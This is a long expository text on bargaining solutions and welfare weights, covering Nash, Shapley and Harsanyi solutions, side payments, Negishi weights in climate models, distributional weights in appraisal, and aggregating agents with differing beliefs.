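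Implied weights also change when the disagreement point stays fixed. Suppose that reform of the Union's customs service really doubles the value of every agreement to the Union, on a scale both sides accept. All four rules then imply a weight of 1/3 for the Union instead of 1/2. So no fixed weights can reproduce any of these rules in every problem. The relative utilitarian solution comes closest, since it always weights the rescaled gains equally, but it rescales them separately for each problem.

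Implied weights don't always pick out the outcome they came from. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Nash's solution divides the cake equally, which implies equal weights. But every division of the whole cake maximizes the equally weighted sum, so Alice and Bob would have to tell their joint agent to divide the cake equally.

### Weights as exchange rates

At Nash's point in the example, Ana's weight is 0.64 and Ben's is 0.36. In a small step along the arc in Ana's favor, Ben therefore loses about 1.8 units of utility for each unit Ana gains. We can treat the weights as prices in tokens, with a unit of Ana's utility priced at 0.64 tokens and a unit of Ben's at 0.36. These prices hold only near this point, because the slope changes along the arc.

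Lloyd Shapley used such weights to select an outcome. His method starts with a guess at the weights and supposes that the agents can transfer weighted utility to each other like money. Two agents would then maximise the weighted total and equally divide the surplus over what they would get without an agreement. If they can reach the resulting utilities without transfers, the guess was right. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley 1967, published 1969) accepts an outcome only if some weights make it both efficient and equitable in this sense.

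Suppose Ana's alternative is worth 0.6 and we guess that she and Ben have equal weights. The largest sum of their utilities is 1.41, which exceeds the disagreement total by 0.81. Half of this surplus would raise Ana's utility to 1.01, more than she could get from the whole good, so the guess is wrong. With weights of 0.64 and 0.36, the largest weighted sum is 0.735, and Ana's alternative is worth 0.385 in weighted units. Each agent gets half of the difference, or 0.175. Dividing by the weights gives gains of 0.27 and 0.49 in the original units, as in Nash's solution. For two agents with a given disagreement point, Shapley's method always gives Nash's solution, since it selects an efficient outcome with equal weighted gains.

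Harsanyi proposed a solution of this kind in 1963. Hart (1994) describes it as a fixed point. We assume certain weights make the utilities comparable, solve the problem with those weights, and then require them to be the right ones at the solution. The agents don't need a common scale in advance, because rescaling a utility function changes the weights but not the outcome.

However, the agents might not find these weights by trial and error. Matveenko considers a process in which they repeatedly equalise their weighted gains at the current weights, then adopt the weights implied by the new point. Suppose Ana and Ben have no alternatives and start with weights of 3 to 1. Equal weighted gains require utilities of 1 to 3, which imply weights of 1 to 3. The next round returns the weights to 3 to 1, so they keep alternating. Matveenko's condition implies that, near the equal split, the process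 converges when γ is below 1/2 and moves away from it when γ is between 1/2 and 1.

With three or more agents, Harsanyi's and Shapley's solutions can differ because they treat subgroups differently. Suppose Ana and Ben can each get 0.5 by working together. If either works with Clara instead, Clara gets 0.9 and her partner gets 0.1. Nobody gets anything alone, and all three together can only choose one of these partnerships or draw lots among them. Alvin Roth proposed a game of this form in 1980 as an objection to Shapley's solution.

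Every partnership yields a total utility of 1, so equal weights support all the possible agreements. If utility were transferable, the three agents would be interchangeable, so Shapley's solution gives each of them 1/3, which they can reach through a lottery. Ana and Ben have good reason to refuse this division, since they can get 0.5 each without Clara.

Harsanyi's solution also requires equal weighted gains within each pair, counting only what the pair can achieve. Ana and Ben can get 0.5 each, but Ana and Clara can get only 0.1 each because Clara can't pass any of her 0.9 to Ana. Each agent's gains from its two possible partnerships add up to 0.6 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben and 0.2 for Clara. Together these exceed the available total by 0.4, so each agent gives up a third of the excess, leaving about 0.47 for Ana, 0.47 for Ben and 0.07 for Clara. Hart computed Harsanyi's solution for Roth's game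 in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, in response to this objection.

Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, derives Harsanyi's solution from axioms that look identical to those Robert Aumann used for Shapley's. The axioms lead to different results because a Harsanyi solution specifies utilities for every subgroup, while a Shapley solution specifies them only for the whole group. In its full form, Harsanyi's solution also includes the threats that subgroups make against each other, which move the disagreement point.

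### Agents who cannot negotiate

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld considers agents who might cooperate without any contact. He starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised, in which twenty people separately choose whether to give every other player 2 dollars or take 5 dollars for themselves. Each player gets 38 dollars if everyone gives and 5 dollars if everyone takes. Taking pays more whatever the others do. But if the players think alike, someone who decides to give has reason to expect that the others will give too.

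Oesterheld applies this reasoning to agents in parts of the universe that are too far apart to affect each other. The argument requires that some of them reason in similar ways, have different goals, care about what happens elsewhere, and treat their own choices as evidence about what others will choose. Agents who consider only the causal effects of their actions would take the 5 dollars.

Suppose Ana and Ben are two such agents, and each controls one unit of the good in their own region. Each agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of the amounts devoted to their aims in the two regions. If they ignore each other, each gets a utility of 1. If each gives their own utility three times the weight of the other's, each devotes 10 per cent of their good to the other's aims, and both get 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.26. If both use equal weights, each gets 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41.

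When Ana and Ben each give their own utility three times the weight of the other's, both could do better. Ana could raise Ben's utility by a small amount ε while lowering her own by about ε/3, and Ben could do the same for her. If both did this, both would gain, and such trades remain possible until they use the same weights. Oesterheld uses this argument against weights that favour oneself, but says he has no formal proof that all such weights are inefficient.

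Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that when each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from separate regions, the outcome is efficient if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of utilities, with positive weights. If some agents use different weights and the frontier in each region is smooth, the outcome is inefficient. Where the frontier has corners, the outcome may still be efficient if the weights differ only slightly.

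Many different common weights are efficient. If Ana and Ben both gave Ana's utility three times the weight of Ben's, she would get 1.90 and he would get 0.63, less than he gets when they ignore each other. Both gain only if Ana's weight is between about 0.37 and 0.63.

One way to choose the weights is to normalise the utility functions and add them. Oesterheld rejects scaling each function from 0 to 1 because some agents would do better without the compromise. Suppose one agent cares almost entirely about a state of the world that is rarely attainable. Another divides all states into good and bad, and most decisions affect which kind comes about. On this scale, the sum will nearly always favour the second agent, so the first has little reason to take part.

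Oesterheld would prefer weights that give every agent the same expected gain from the compromise, which is the egalitarian solution's condition applied to expectations. This condition also needs a common scale, but he points out that a mistake about the scale would change only the sizes of the gains, and every agent would still gain. He leaves open how to measure the gains, but suggests variance normalisation as a promising direction for research.

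Treutlein argues against variance normalisation with an example of two players who each choose between two actions. The four possible outcomes give them utilities of (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). If each player acts in their own interest, they reach (0, 0). If we count the outcomes as equally likely, the variances are equal, so the method adds the utilities with equal weight. The sum is highest at (−1, 3), which leaves the first player worse off than without the compromise.

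The example is weaker than it looks, because no method could make the compromise attractive to the first player, who can't get more than 0 from any outcome. But the same problem can arise under any normalisation that ignores the disagreement point, even when both agents could gain. It does for Ana and Ben under equal weights when her alternative is worth 0.8.

Treutlein therefore proposes using a bargaining solution to choose the outcome and deriving the common weights from it. Every reasonable solution leaves all agents at least as well off as they would be if they failed to agree. Agents without contact also need a rule they can all find independently, and Treutlein thinks a simple rule with plausible axioms is a natural candidate. He prefers Nash's solution, partly because several models of haggling lead to it.

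In the best-known of these models, Ana and Ben take turns making offers, and after each rejection the talks collapse with a small probability p. Each offers the other just enough to prevent a rejection. Ana's offer therefore gives Ben 1 − p times the gain he would get from his own next offer, and Ben's offer gives Ana 1 − p times the gain she would get from hers, so the product of their gains is the same for both offers. Along the frontier, this product rises up to Nash's point and then falls, so the two offers lie on opposite sides of that point. As p approaches zero, both offers converge to it.

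Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats agents who share a goal. Suppose three agents can each gain up to one unit of utility, and two of them have the same utility function. If those two each gain g, the third gains 1 − g. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets g at 1/2, as if the pair were a single agent. Nash's solution maximises g·g·(1 − g) and sets g at 2/3.

The case for Nash's solution as a meeting point is weaker than the case for common weights. Treutlein notes that Nash's solution appears in many more papers than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but this may be because Nash published first, and agents elsewhere may have a different history. It's also unclear what the disagreement point should be for agents who never negotiate. Treutlein considers using the outcome in which each agent pursues only its own goals, but leaves the question open.

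If the agents settle on the same outcome, common weights can make it easier to carry out. Oesterheld shows that when each agent's utility is a sum of contributions from separate regions, the joint objective is too, so each agent can maximise its own region's part without knowing what the others do. This doesn't work when the value of one agent's action depends on the actions of others. In another game adapted from Hofstadter, twenty people receive a letter, and those who reply win a billion dollars each if exactly five of them do so. The sum of their winnings is highest when exactly five reply, but none of them can work out from this whether to reply. If they have no way to tell themselves apart, their best option is for each to reply with probability 1/4, which gives about a 20 per cent chance that exactly five reply.

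## Side payments, markets and weights that follow wealth

So far Ana and Ben have divided goods or drawn lots for them without paying each other. Suppose they inherit a piano worth £500 to Ana and £800 to Ben, and neither gets it unless they agree. If they toss a coin for it, their expected gains are £250 and £400. If Ben takes the piano and pays Ana £400, each gains £400, which is £150 more than Ana expects from the coin toss and the same as Ben expects.

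A side payment is a transfer of money or another valued resource that accompanies a joint decision. The simplest theory assumes that both agents value money linearly. If v₁(x) and v₂(x) are the values in pounds that Ana and Ben place on a decision x, and Ben pays Ana an amount t, their utilities are

v₁(x) + t and v₂(x) − t.

Economists call such utilities quasilinear. The payment cancels when we add the utilities, so the total depends only on the decision. For a given decision, payments move the agents along a line where one agent gains each pound the other loses. The decision with the largest total value gives the highest line, which is the Pareto frontier. For the piano, this line is u₁ + u₂ = 800.

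Efficiency therefore requires that Ben get the piano, but it doesn't determine what he pays. Choosing weights does little to settle the payment, because the utility frontier here is a straight line. If the weights are unequal, maximizing the weighted sum requires the agent with the lower weight to hand over all their money. If the weights are equal, every payment gives the same weighted sum.

The agents can use the disagreement point to divide the surplus, which is the total value of the agreement minus what they would have without it. If neither gets the piano without an agreement, the surplus is £800, and equal gains require Ben to pay £400. If Ana already owns the piano, the surplus is £300 and Ben pays £650. He gets the piano in both cases. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a LessWrong post, points out that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both divide the surplus equally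 on a straight frontier like this one.

This requires that the agents have enough money. If Ben has only £300 and Ana doesn't own the piano, he can take it and pay her £300, which leaves him with a gain of £500. He can raise her gain further only by giving her some chance of getting the piano instead, and he loses £8 for every £5 she gains that way. Nash's solution then gives Ana about £306 and Ben £490, while the egalitarian solution gives each £377.

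### A billion dollars in tokens

The post's main example is a pile of tokens worth far more to one agent than to the other. In the version its commenters discuss, Alice can exchange each of 100 tokens for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can't pay each other, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. The egalitarian solution in dollars is far worse, because it gives Alice almost all the tokens and leaves each agent with about a dollar.

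With side payments, Bob takes all the tokens and exchanges them for $1 billion. The post proposes that he give Alice half. Solutions that ignore the units of utility don't account for the waste in the 50–50 split of tokens, because on a 0–1 scale the frontier is the same whether Bob's tokens are worth a cent or $10 million. Allowing payments adds the missing information about how much one agent's gain could buy for the other.

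A commenter doubted that $500 million each was fair. An even split would still give Alice $500 million if she too could exchange tokens for $10 million each, so Bob gets nothing extra for his better exchange rate. The poster replied that Alice's rate is irrelevant because a sensible group would never use it. Neither Alice nor Bob can get the billion dollars without the other's consent, and in that respect they are in the same position. The poster had assumed that Bob got his rate by luck, and would repay him for any costs of acquiring it before splitting the rest.

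Both views are reasonable, but they suit different disagreement points. If either agent's refusal leaves both with nothing, Alice's exchange rate affects neither the surplus nor her power to refuse. If each instead owns 50 tokens from the start, then without a deal Alice has 50 cents and Bob has $500 million. Trading her tokens to Bob creates a surplus of almost $500 million, and splitting it equally leaves her with about $250 million and him with about $750 million. If her rate were as good as his, her tokens would be worth $500 million without a deal. So when the agents start with equal shares of the tokens, her exchange rate matters in the way the commenter wanted.

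Another commenter thought that a purely self-interested Alice should expect no more than a dollar, the most she could get from any split of the tokens without payments. That is plausible if Bob makes one final offer that Alice can only accept or refuse. If she can make a counteroffer, as in the alternating-offers model, she has no reason to settle for a dollar.

The poster also argues that side payments make utilities comparable, because the price Alice accepts for a token shows how much she values it. That price shows what the token is worth to her in dollars, but not whether a dollar matters as much to her as it does to Bob. If Alice is poor and Bob is rich, the assumption that both value money linearly probably fails, and maximising total dollars then no longer gives their utilities equal weight.

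### What a market maximises

In a competitive equilibrium, consumers buy the best goods they can afford, firms maximise their profits, and prices make supply equal demand. Nobody has to compare one person's utility with another's. Yet Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that the outcome maximises a weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. Each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more pound.

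Suppose Ana owns 40 units of wheat and 50 of wine, and Ben owns 10 units of wheat. Each person's utility is the sum of the utilities they get from the two goods, both given by the usual formula with curvature γ. Ana and Ben have the same tastes and there are 50 units of each good, so the equilibrium prices are equal, say £1 a unit. Ana's wealth is £90 and Ben's is £10. Ben trades 5 units of wheat for 5 of wine, which leaves him with 5 units of each good and Ana with 45.

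To find the weights, let λ be a consumer's marginal utility of income. A consumer who maximizes utility gets the same utility from the last pound spent on each good, so the marginal utility of a good with price p is λp. Giving the consumer's utility function a weight of 1/λ makes the weighted marginal utility p, which is the same for everyone. Moving a little wheat from Ana to Ben then leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Since marginal utility never rises, no larger change can increase the sum either. DeLong, in *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, starts by requiring that no small transfer of a commodity raise the weighted sum, and derives from this that weight times marginal utility of wealth must be the same for everyone.

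In the example, λ is 45^(−γ) for Ana and 5^(−γ) for Ben, so the ratio of their weights is

(45/5)^γ = 9^γ.

The weights are 9 to 1 at γ = 1, 81 to 1 at γ = 2 and 3 to 1 at γ = 1/2. The power formula for shares turns each of these ratios back into a 9 to 1 division. At γ = 0, both agents value money linearly, and the weights are equal whatever their wealth.

Negishi used this result to prove that an equilibrium exists. For any set of weights, some allocation maximises the weighted sum, and it comes with prices that measure how much a little more of each good would add to the sum. At those prices, some consumers may receive goods worth more than their wealth. With equal weights, for instance, Ben would receive 25 units of each good, worth £50, although he has only £10. Negishi's procedure lowers the weights of people who overspend and raises those of people who underspend. He showed that some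 set of weights needs no further change, and there everyone's spending equals their wealth. The proof assumes among other things that marginal utility never rises, that returns to scale in production never increase, and that everyone starts with some of every good. (Ben starts without wine, but in his case the procedure works anyway.)

Argenziano and Gilboa say the market's weights reflect a principle of "one dollar one vote". Taken literally, this fits only logarithmic utility, where weights are proportional to wealth. In a worked economy in *The Economy's Potential* (2022), each consumer's weight is likewise their share of total income. Ana has nine times Ben's wealth, but at γ = 2 she has 81 times his weight. For every γ, one more pound adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever gets it.

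These weights follow from who owned what at the start, and the theorem doesn't justify them. If Ana gave Ben £40 worth of goods before they traded, each would have £50, and the market would maximise the equally weighted sum. According to Paul Samuelson, many early economists who believed in diminishing marginal utility thought that money spent in the market could count as ethically equal votes only after a redistribution of wealth.

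### Negishi weights in climate models

Climate economists use these weights in policy analysis. Their integrated assessment models combine a model of the economy with a simple model of the climate, and many compute the emission cuts that maximise welfare over several centuries. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) lists RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH among the well-known regional models with Negishi weights.

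If a regional climate-policy model gives everyone's utility equal weight and nothing limits transfers, it will move income from rich regions to poor ones until they are equally well off, because a dollar adds more utility in a poor region. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes modellers who feared that without such limits climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

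Stanton describes how modellers prevent this. They first run the model without weights or transfers between regions. They then set the weight for each region and period equal to the inverse of its marginal utility of consumption. In a second run with these weights, a dollar counts the same in every region at any given time, so redistribution would not increase the weighted sum. In Lang's version of RICE, where γ is 1.5, the weight on welfare in Africa in 2025 is about one seventieth of that in the United States.

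The weights also affect carbon prices. A region cuts emissions until cutting the next tonne would cost as much as its carbon price. With Negishi weights, every region faces the same price, equal to the total dollar damage from one more tonne. A uniform price achieves a given total cut at the lowest monetary cost. If everyone's utility has equal weight and transfers are impossible, the best prices are inversely proportional to each region's marginal utility. If Ana and Ben were two regions with consumption of 90 and 10 per person, Ana's price would be nine times Ben's at γ = 1.

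Lang compares three policies, none of which allows transfers, in a model with twelve regions. The prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Weights and type of price | Price in 2025 | Total industrial emissions | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights, one price | $25 | – | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one price | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 in Africa to $338 in the US | 21% lower | 2.60°C |

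Equal weights need not lead to stricter policy, since cutting emissions also costs poor regions money. Lang proves that, with two regions, equal weights raise the common price exactly when the poorer region prefers a higher common price than the richer one does. In the simulation, Africa's preferred price is $64 and the United States' is $30. Africa has the highest damages relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang gives Africa the same damage function for temperature as the United States, the two sets of weights lead to the same peak warming under a common price. The effect of equal weights in the simulation therefore depends heavily on the damage estimates for one region.

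Lang also relates the common price to voting. Suppose each tonne does the same damage, and a given price leads each region to cut emissions in proportion to the size of its economy. The Negishi price is then the average of the regions' preferred prices, weighted by wealth. With logarithmic utility and equal weights, the common price is roughly the average weighted by population. If Ana and Ben stood for equally populous regions with wealth of 90 and 10 and preferred prices of $30 and $64, the Negishi price would be about $33 and the equal-weights price about $47.

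### The dispute over these weights

Stanton mainly objects that the models treat welfare as more valuable in rich regions, and that most people who use the results don't know it. Modellers often describe the procedure as equalising the "shadow price of capital", which hides its meaning from anyone without training in economics.

She also finds the models inconsistent. They assume that future people will be richer, and therefore count a dollar of future damage for less than a dollar of present cost. At γ = 1.5, a dollar is worth 35 per cent as much to someone with twice the consumption. The models apply this reduction to a richer person born a century from now, but the weights cancel it for a richer person alive today. Diminishing marginal utility therefore supports postponing emission cuts but not shifting their cost to rich regions.

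A more technical criticism is that RICE recalculates the weights for every period, whereas Negishi's theorem assigns each agent one weight. Lang reports work by Francis Dennig, Johannes Emmerling, David Anthoff and others showing that the changing weights distort how each region trades present against future consumption. The resulting plan isn't Pareto efficient, although efficiency was much of the appeal of Negishi's method.

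William Nordhaus, who developed RICE, defends the weights as a way to calculate what competitive markets would do if emissions carried the right price. If the distribution of wealth is unacceptable, he writes, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling ethical force. This is a good defence of using the weights to forecast, but it is much weaker when someone presents the resulting carbon price as the best one for the world to adopt.

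Modellers have also argued that large transfers between regions are politically unrealistic. Stanton replies that foreign aid and debt relief already redistribute income modestly. But even if transfers were impossible, that would restrict the feasible set without justifying a change in the weights. Lang forbids transfers and keeps the weights equal, which prevents large income flows to poor regions and still leads to a different climate policy. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point against Stanton's statement that Negishi-weighted policies would be optimal in a world without redistribution.

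A last defence would use an efficient carbon price for the climate and transfers for inequality. The two problems can be separated this way only if the efficient amount of emission cuts doesn't depend on who holds the wealth. That would be true for quasilinear agents, just as the piano goes to Ben however they divide the money. But people's willingness to pay for a stable climate depends on their income, so the efficient amount of cuts generally changes when wealth changes hands. The transfers also address inequality only if they are actually made.

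Stanton suggests that modellers could publish results with and without the weights, or maximise total income and drop diminishing marginal utility over time as well as between regions. They could also use models that simulate policies without maximising welfare. Some models, including versions of FUND and PAGE, instead use equity weights, which give a dollar more weight in a poorer region.

### Income weights in official appraisal

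Governments face the same choice when they compare the costs and benefits of a road or a regulation. Adding up pounds treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone, as Negishi weights do. A distributional weight multiplies each group's gains and losses in money by a number that is larger for poorer groups. If Ana's and Ben's utilities count equally and their wealth is £90 and £10, a pound for Ben should count as much as £9 for Ana at γ = 1, or £81 at γ = 2. A project that gives Ana £2 and costs Ben £1 passes the unweighted test but fails the weighted one at γ = 1, because Ben's loss counts as much as a £9 loss for Ana.

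The usual argument for the unweighted test is that Ana could compensate Ben and still be better off. Stanton quotes Amartya Sen's reply that such tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". The test is redundant if Ana does pay Ben, because both then gain, and unconvincing if she doesn't, because Ben is still a pound worse off.

In the United States, a 2023 revision of the federal guidance, Circular A-4, allowed analysts to use distributional weights. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* includes distributional effects in the social value of a proposal. In *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, Civil Service World welcomes the new edition's stronger guidance to use distributional weights where they are relevant, but in *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the Greater London Authority finds no major new guidance on distributional analysis.

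British practice also has an inconsistency like the one Stanton found in climate models. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets a rate of 3.5 per cent a year for the first thirty years. Of this, 0.5 points reflect impatience, 1 point reflects the risk of catastrophe, and 2 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer and value an extra pound less. Analysts therefore apply diminishing marginal utility whenever they compare different years, but they apply it between rich and poor people in the same year only when they choose to use distributional weights.

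Anyone who weights benefits by income must work out who receives them. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviews a method for weighting the benefits of transport projects, and considers how benefits in one market pass into others. For example, a faster train may save poor tenants time but also raise their rents. If their rents rise by as much as the time saved is worth, a weight based on the tenants' incomes will overstate the project's value, because their landlords receive the gain.

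## When the agents hold different beliefs

An efficient plan uses the same weights in every situation only if the agents agree on how probable each situation is. When they disagree, both may want to bet, and a group that settles their bets must then give more weight to the winner's utility.

Critch and Russell describe a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27.

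No fixed weights lead the robot to do this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the weighted sum is highest when the robot splits the cake, whatever its colour. Below 1/3 Bob always gets the whole cake, and above 2/3 Alice does. At exactly 1/3 the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob. It could then choose between them based on the colour, but Alice would never get more than half.

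### How the weights change

The supporting-line result still holds when Ana and Ben disagree about probabilities and each judges a plan by their own expected utility. An efficient plan therefore maximises

w·E_A[u_A] + (1 − w)·E_B[u_B],

where E_A is an expectation under Ana's probabilities and E_B is one under Ben's. If p_A(s) and p_B(s) are the probabilities they give to situation s, the part of this sum that depends on what the group does in s is

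w·p_A(s)·u_A + (1 − w)·p_B(s)·u_B.

The plan must maximise this part separately for each situation s, so in s the group acts as if Ana's and Ben's weights were proportional to w·p_A(s) and (1 − w)·p_B(s).

Critch proves the general result for a machine that observes and acts many times. Let o stand for everything the machine has observed so far. An efficient machine chooses the action a that maximises

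w·P_A(o)·E_A[u_A | o, a] + (1 − w)·P_B(o)·E_B[u_B | o, a].

P_A(o) is the probability that Ana's original beliefs assigned to these observations, given the actions the machine took. Her predictions of the actions themselves do not affect it. E_A[u_A | o, a] is the utility she would expect from action a after learning o, assuming that the machine follows the same rule at every later step, so we solve for the last step first and work backwards.

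The machine judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. If Ben thinks his seeds will thrive in the north field and Ana thinks they will die there, the machine counts planting them there as good for Ben. But it updates his beliefs on everything it has observed, so it doesn't act on opinions he would have given up if he had seen the same evidence.

After each observation, the machine multiplies each agent's weight by the probability that agent assigned to that observation given the earlier ones, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

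This looks like Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, and Critch's proof shows why by using an imaginary coin toss before the machine starts. With probability w, the world works as Ana believes and only her utility function matters; otherwise, Ben's beliefs and utility function apply. A single agent maximising expected utility without seeing the coin would have exactly the objective above. As this agent learned about the world, it would revise its probability that the coin had chosen Ana, and that probability is her current weight. Critch admits that the coin mixes questions of fact with questions of value. He suggests that people who behaved in roughly this way might feel that observing the world had answered a moral question.

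If Ana and Ben share the same beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are always equal and cancel, so the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If they share a utility function but have different beliefs, the machine maximises that utility under a weighted average of their probabilities. An agent who loses weight in this case loses nothing they care about, because the machine still maximises the same utility and only relies more on the agent whose predictions were better. Bets arise when the agents differ in both their beliefs and their utility functions.

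### A single observation

Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and are about to learn whether some event has happened. Ana gives it a probability of 0.9 and Ben gives it 0.2. If it has happened, the weights become proportional to 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.10, so Ana's weight rises to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. If it hasn't, they become proportional to 0.05 and 0.40, and her weight falls to 0.11. The group then divides the good, with γ = 1/2.

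| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | What that agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weight | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Ben's weight | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Ana's utility | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Ben's utility | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

Each agent expects to end with a weight of about 0.75. Each also expects more utility than the 0.71 it would get from an equal split, so both accept the arrangement.

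Agents never expect their own weight to fall, because they think the observations that would raise it are the likely ones. With logarithmic utility, this also guarantees that neither expects to lose by the arrangement. With other utility functions, they may have to adjust the starting weights. Suppose γ = 0, and Ana and Ben give the event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.55. Starting from equal weights, Ana gets the whole good if the event happens and Ben gets it otherwise. Ben expects 0.45 from this, less than the 0.5 he would get from an equal split. If he also has a one-in-ten chance of getting the good when the event happens, he expects 0.505 and Ana expects 0.54, so both expect to do better than with an equal split.

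Small disagreements may not change what the robot does. If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent sure of their colours, equal starting weights would become 0.6 and 0.4. The robot would still split the cake, because Alice would get all of it only if her weight passed 2/3.

### Experiments on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent that follows this rule and placed it in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent walks across a grid. They gave it two principals. The first wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so that one move in five sends the agent to the wrong square.

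In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. The first principal had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so eight successes multiplied the ratio of the first principal's weight to the second's by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had considered failure impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

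Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point, because a principal who expects to lose might be tempted to end the cooperation. They did this by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times under that principal's beliefs. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal could tell after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1. The runs show that the program behaves as the theorem requires, but they provide no evidence about whether real owners would accept such a machine.

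### Agreement for opposite reasons

Ana and Ben each expect to end with three quarters of the influence, but they can't both be right, because their expected weights sum to one whatever the true probability of the event. A stronger reason to doubt the bet is that it lowers their total utility either way. The total is 1.19 if the event happens and 1.12 if it doesn't, compared with 1.41 under an equal split. An observer who counted both utilities equally would therefore reject the bet without knowing anything about the event.

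*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen each assign a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each puts his own chance at 85 per cent, so both prefer to fight. But the duel lowers their total utility by 4 whoever wins, and they would not fight if they had similar beliefs about who would win.

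Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, calls such agreement spurious. In his example, a poor country with old traditions can have a free bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life intact. Mongin holds that an outside organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to build the bridge. In his view, a preference is not itself a reason, so an observer has to look at the reasons behind it, and here these conflict, which gives the observer no more reason to oppose the bridge than to support it.

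Such cases are common. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of subjective probability, two people who disagree about probabilities and rank just two outcomes in opposite order will spuriously agree about infinitely many choices. For example, suppose Ana prefers outcome c to outcome d and thinks an event is more likely than not, while Ben prefers d to c and thinks the event is less likely than not. Both will then prefer "c if it happens, d if it doesn't" to the reverse.

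Spurious agreement also prevents a group from acting like an ordinary individual. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) assumes that the group, like each member, has one set of probabilities and one utility function, and that it respects its members' unanimous preferences. Under some technical conditions, the group's preferences must then be dictatorial, meaning that its probabilities or its utility function copy one member's. If the group must also adopt any member's preference that no other member opposes, no group preferences satisfy all the conditions.

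The formula for shifting weights explains the conflict. To respect unanimity, the group's ratio of weights in situation s must be proportional to p_A(s)/p_B(s). In the single-observation example, the ratio is 4.5 to 1 if the event happens and 1 to 8 if it doesn't. But a group with one utility function, c·u_A + d·u_B, uses the ratio c to d in every situation. The two requirements are compatible only if Ana and Ben have the same beliefs or one of them has no weight. Critch's machine avoids the problem because it doesn't have a single utility function in this sense. Its ranking of two divisions of the good depends on what it has observed, even when the observation doesn't affect what either division is worth to Ana or Ben.

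### Averaging the beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues keep the assumption that the group has one set of probabilities and one utility function, but weaken the unanimity condition. When every member is indifferent between two prospects, the group must be too, but only if the members agree on the probabilities of the prospects' possible results. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and that its probabilities must be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that sum to one. Further conditions ensure that none of the weights is negative.

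The first half of this result is Harsanyi's theorem applied to prospects whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The second half is more surprising, because the condition seems to concern only tastes. Suppose every member assigns an event probability 1/2. Each is then indifferent between "x if it happens, y if it doesn't" and the reverse, so the group must be indifferent too. If the group prefers x to y, it can be indifferent only if it also assigns the event probability 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues extend this argument to events on which the members disagree.

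A group that gave Ana's and Ben's beliefs equal weight would put the probability of their event at 0.55. If it also gave their utilities equal weight, it would divide the good equally whether or not the event happened. It would prefer that the two gentlemen not fight. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement to a duel can't justify it, not that duels should be banned.

Brandl adds conditions that determine the weights. Under these conditions, the group's utility is the sum of the members' utilities on the 0–1 scale, and its probabilities are the simple average of theirs. In his example, Ann and Bill advise on a choice between action f, which leads to result a or b depending on the state of the world, and action g, which always leads to c.

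| | Probability of a under f | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Expected utility of f | Expected utility of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
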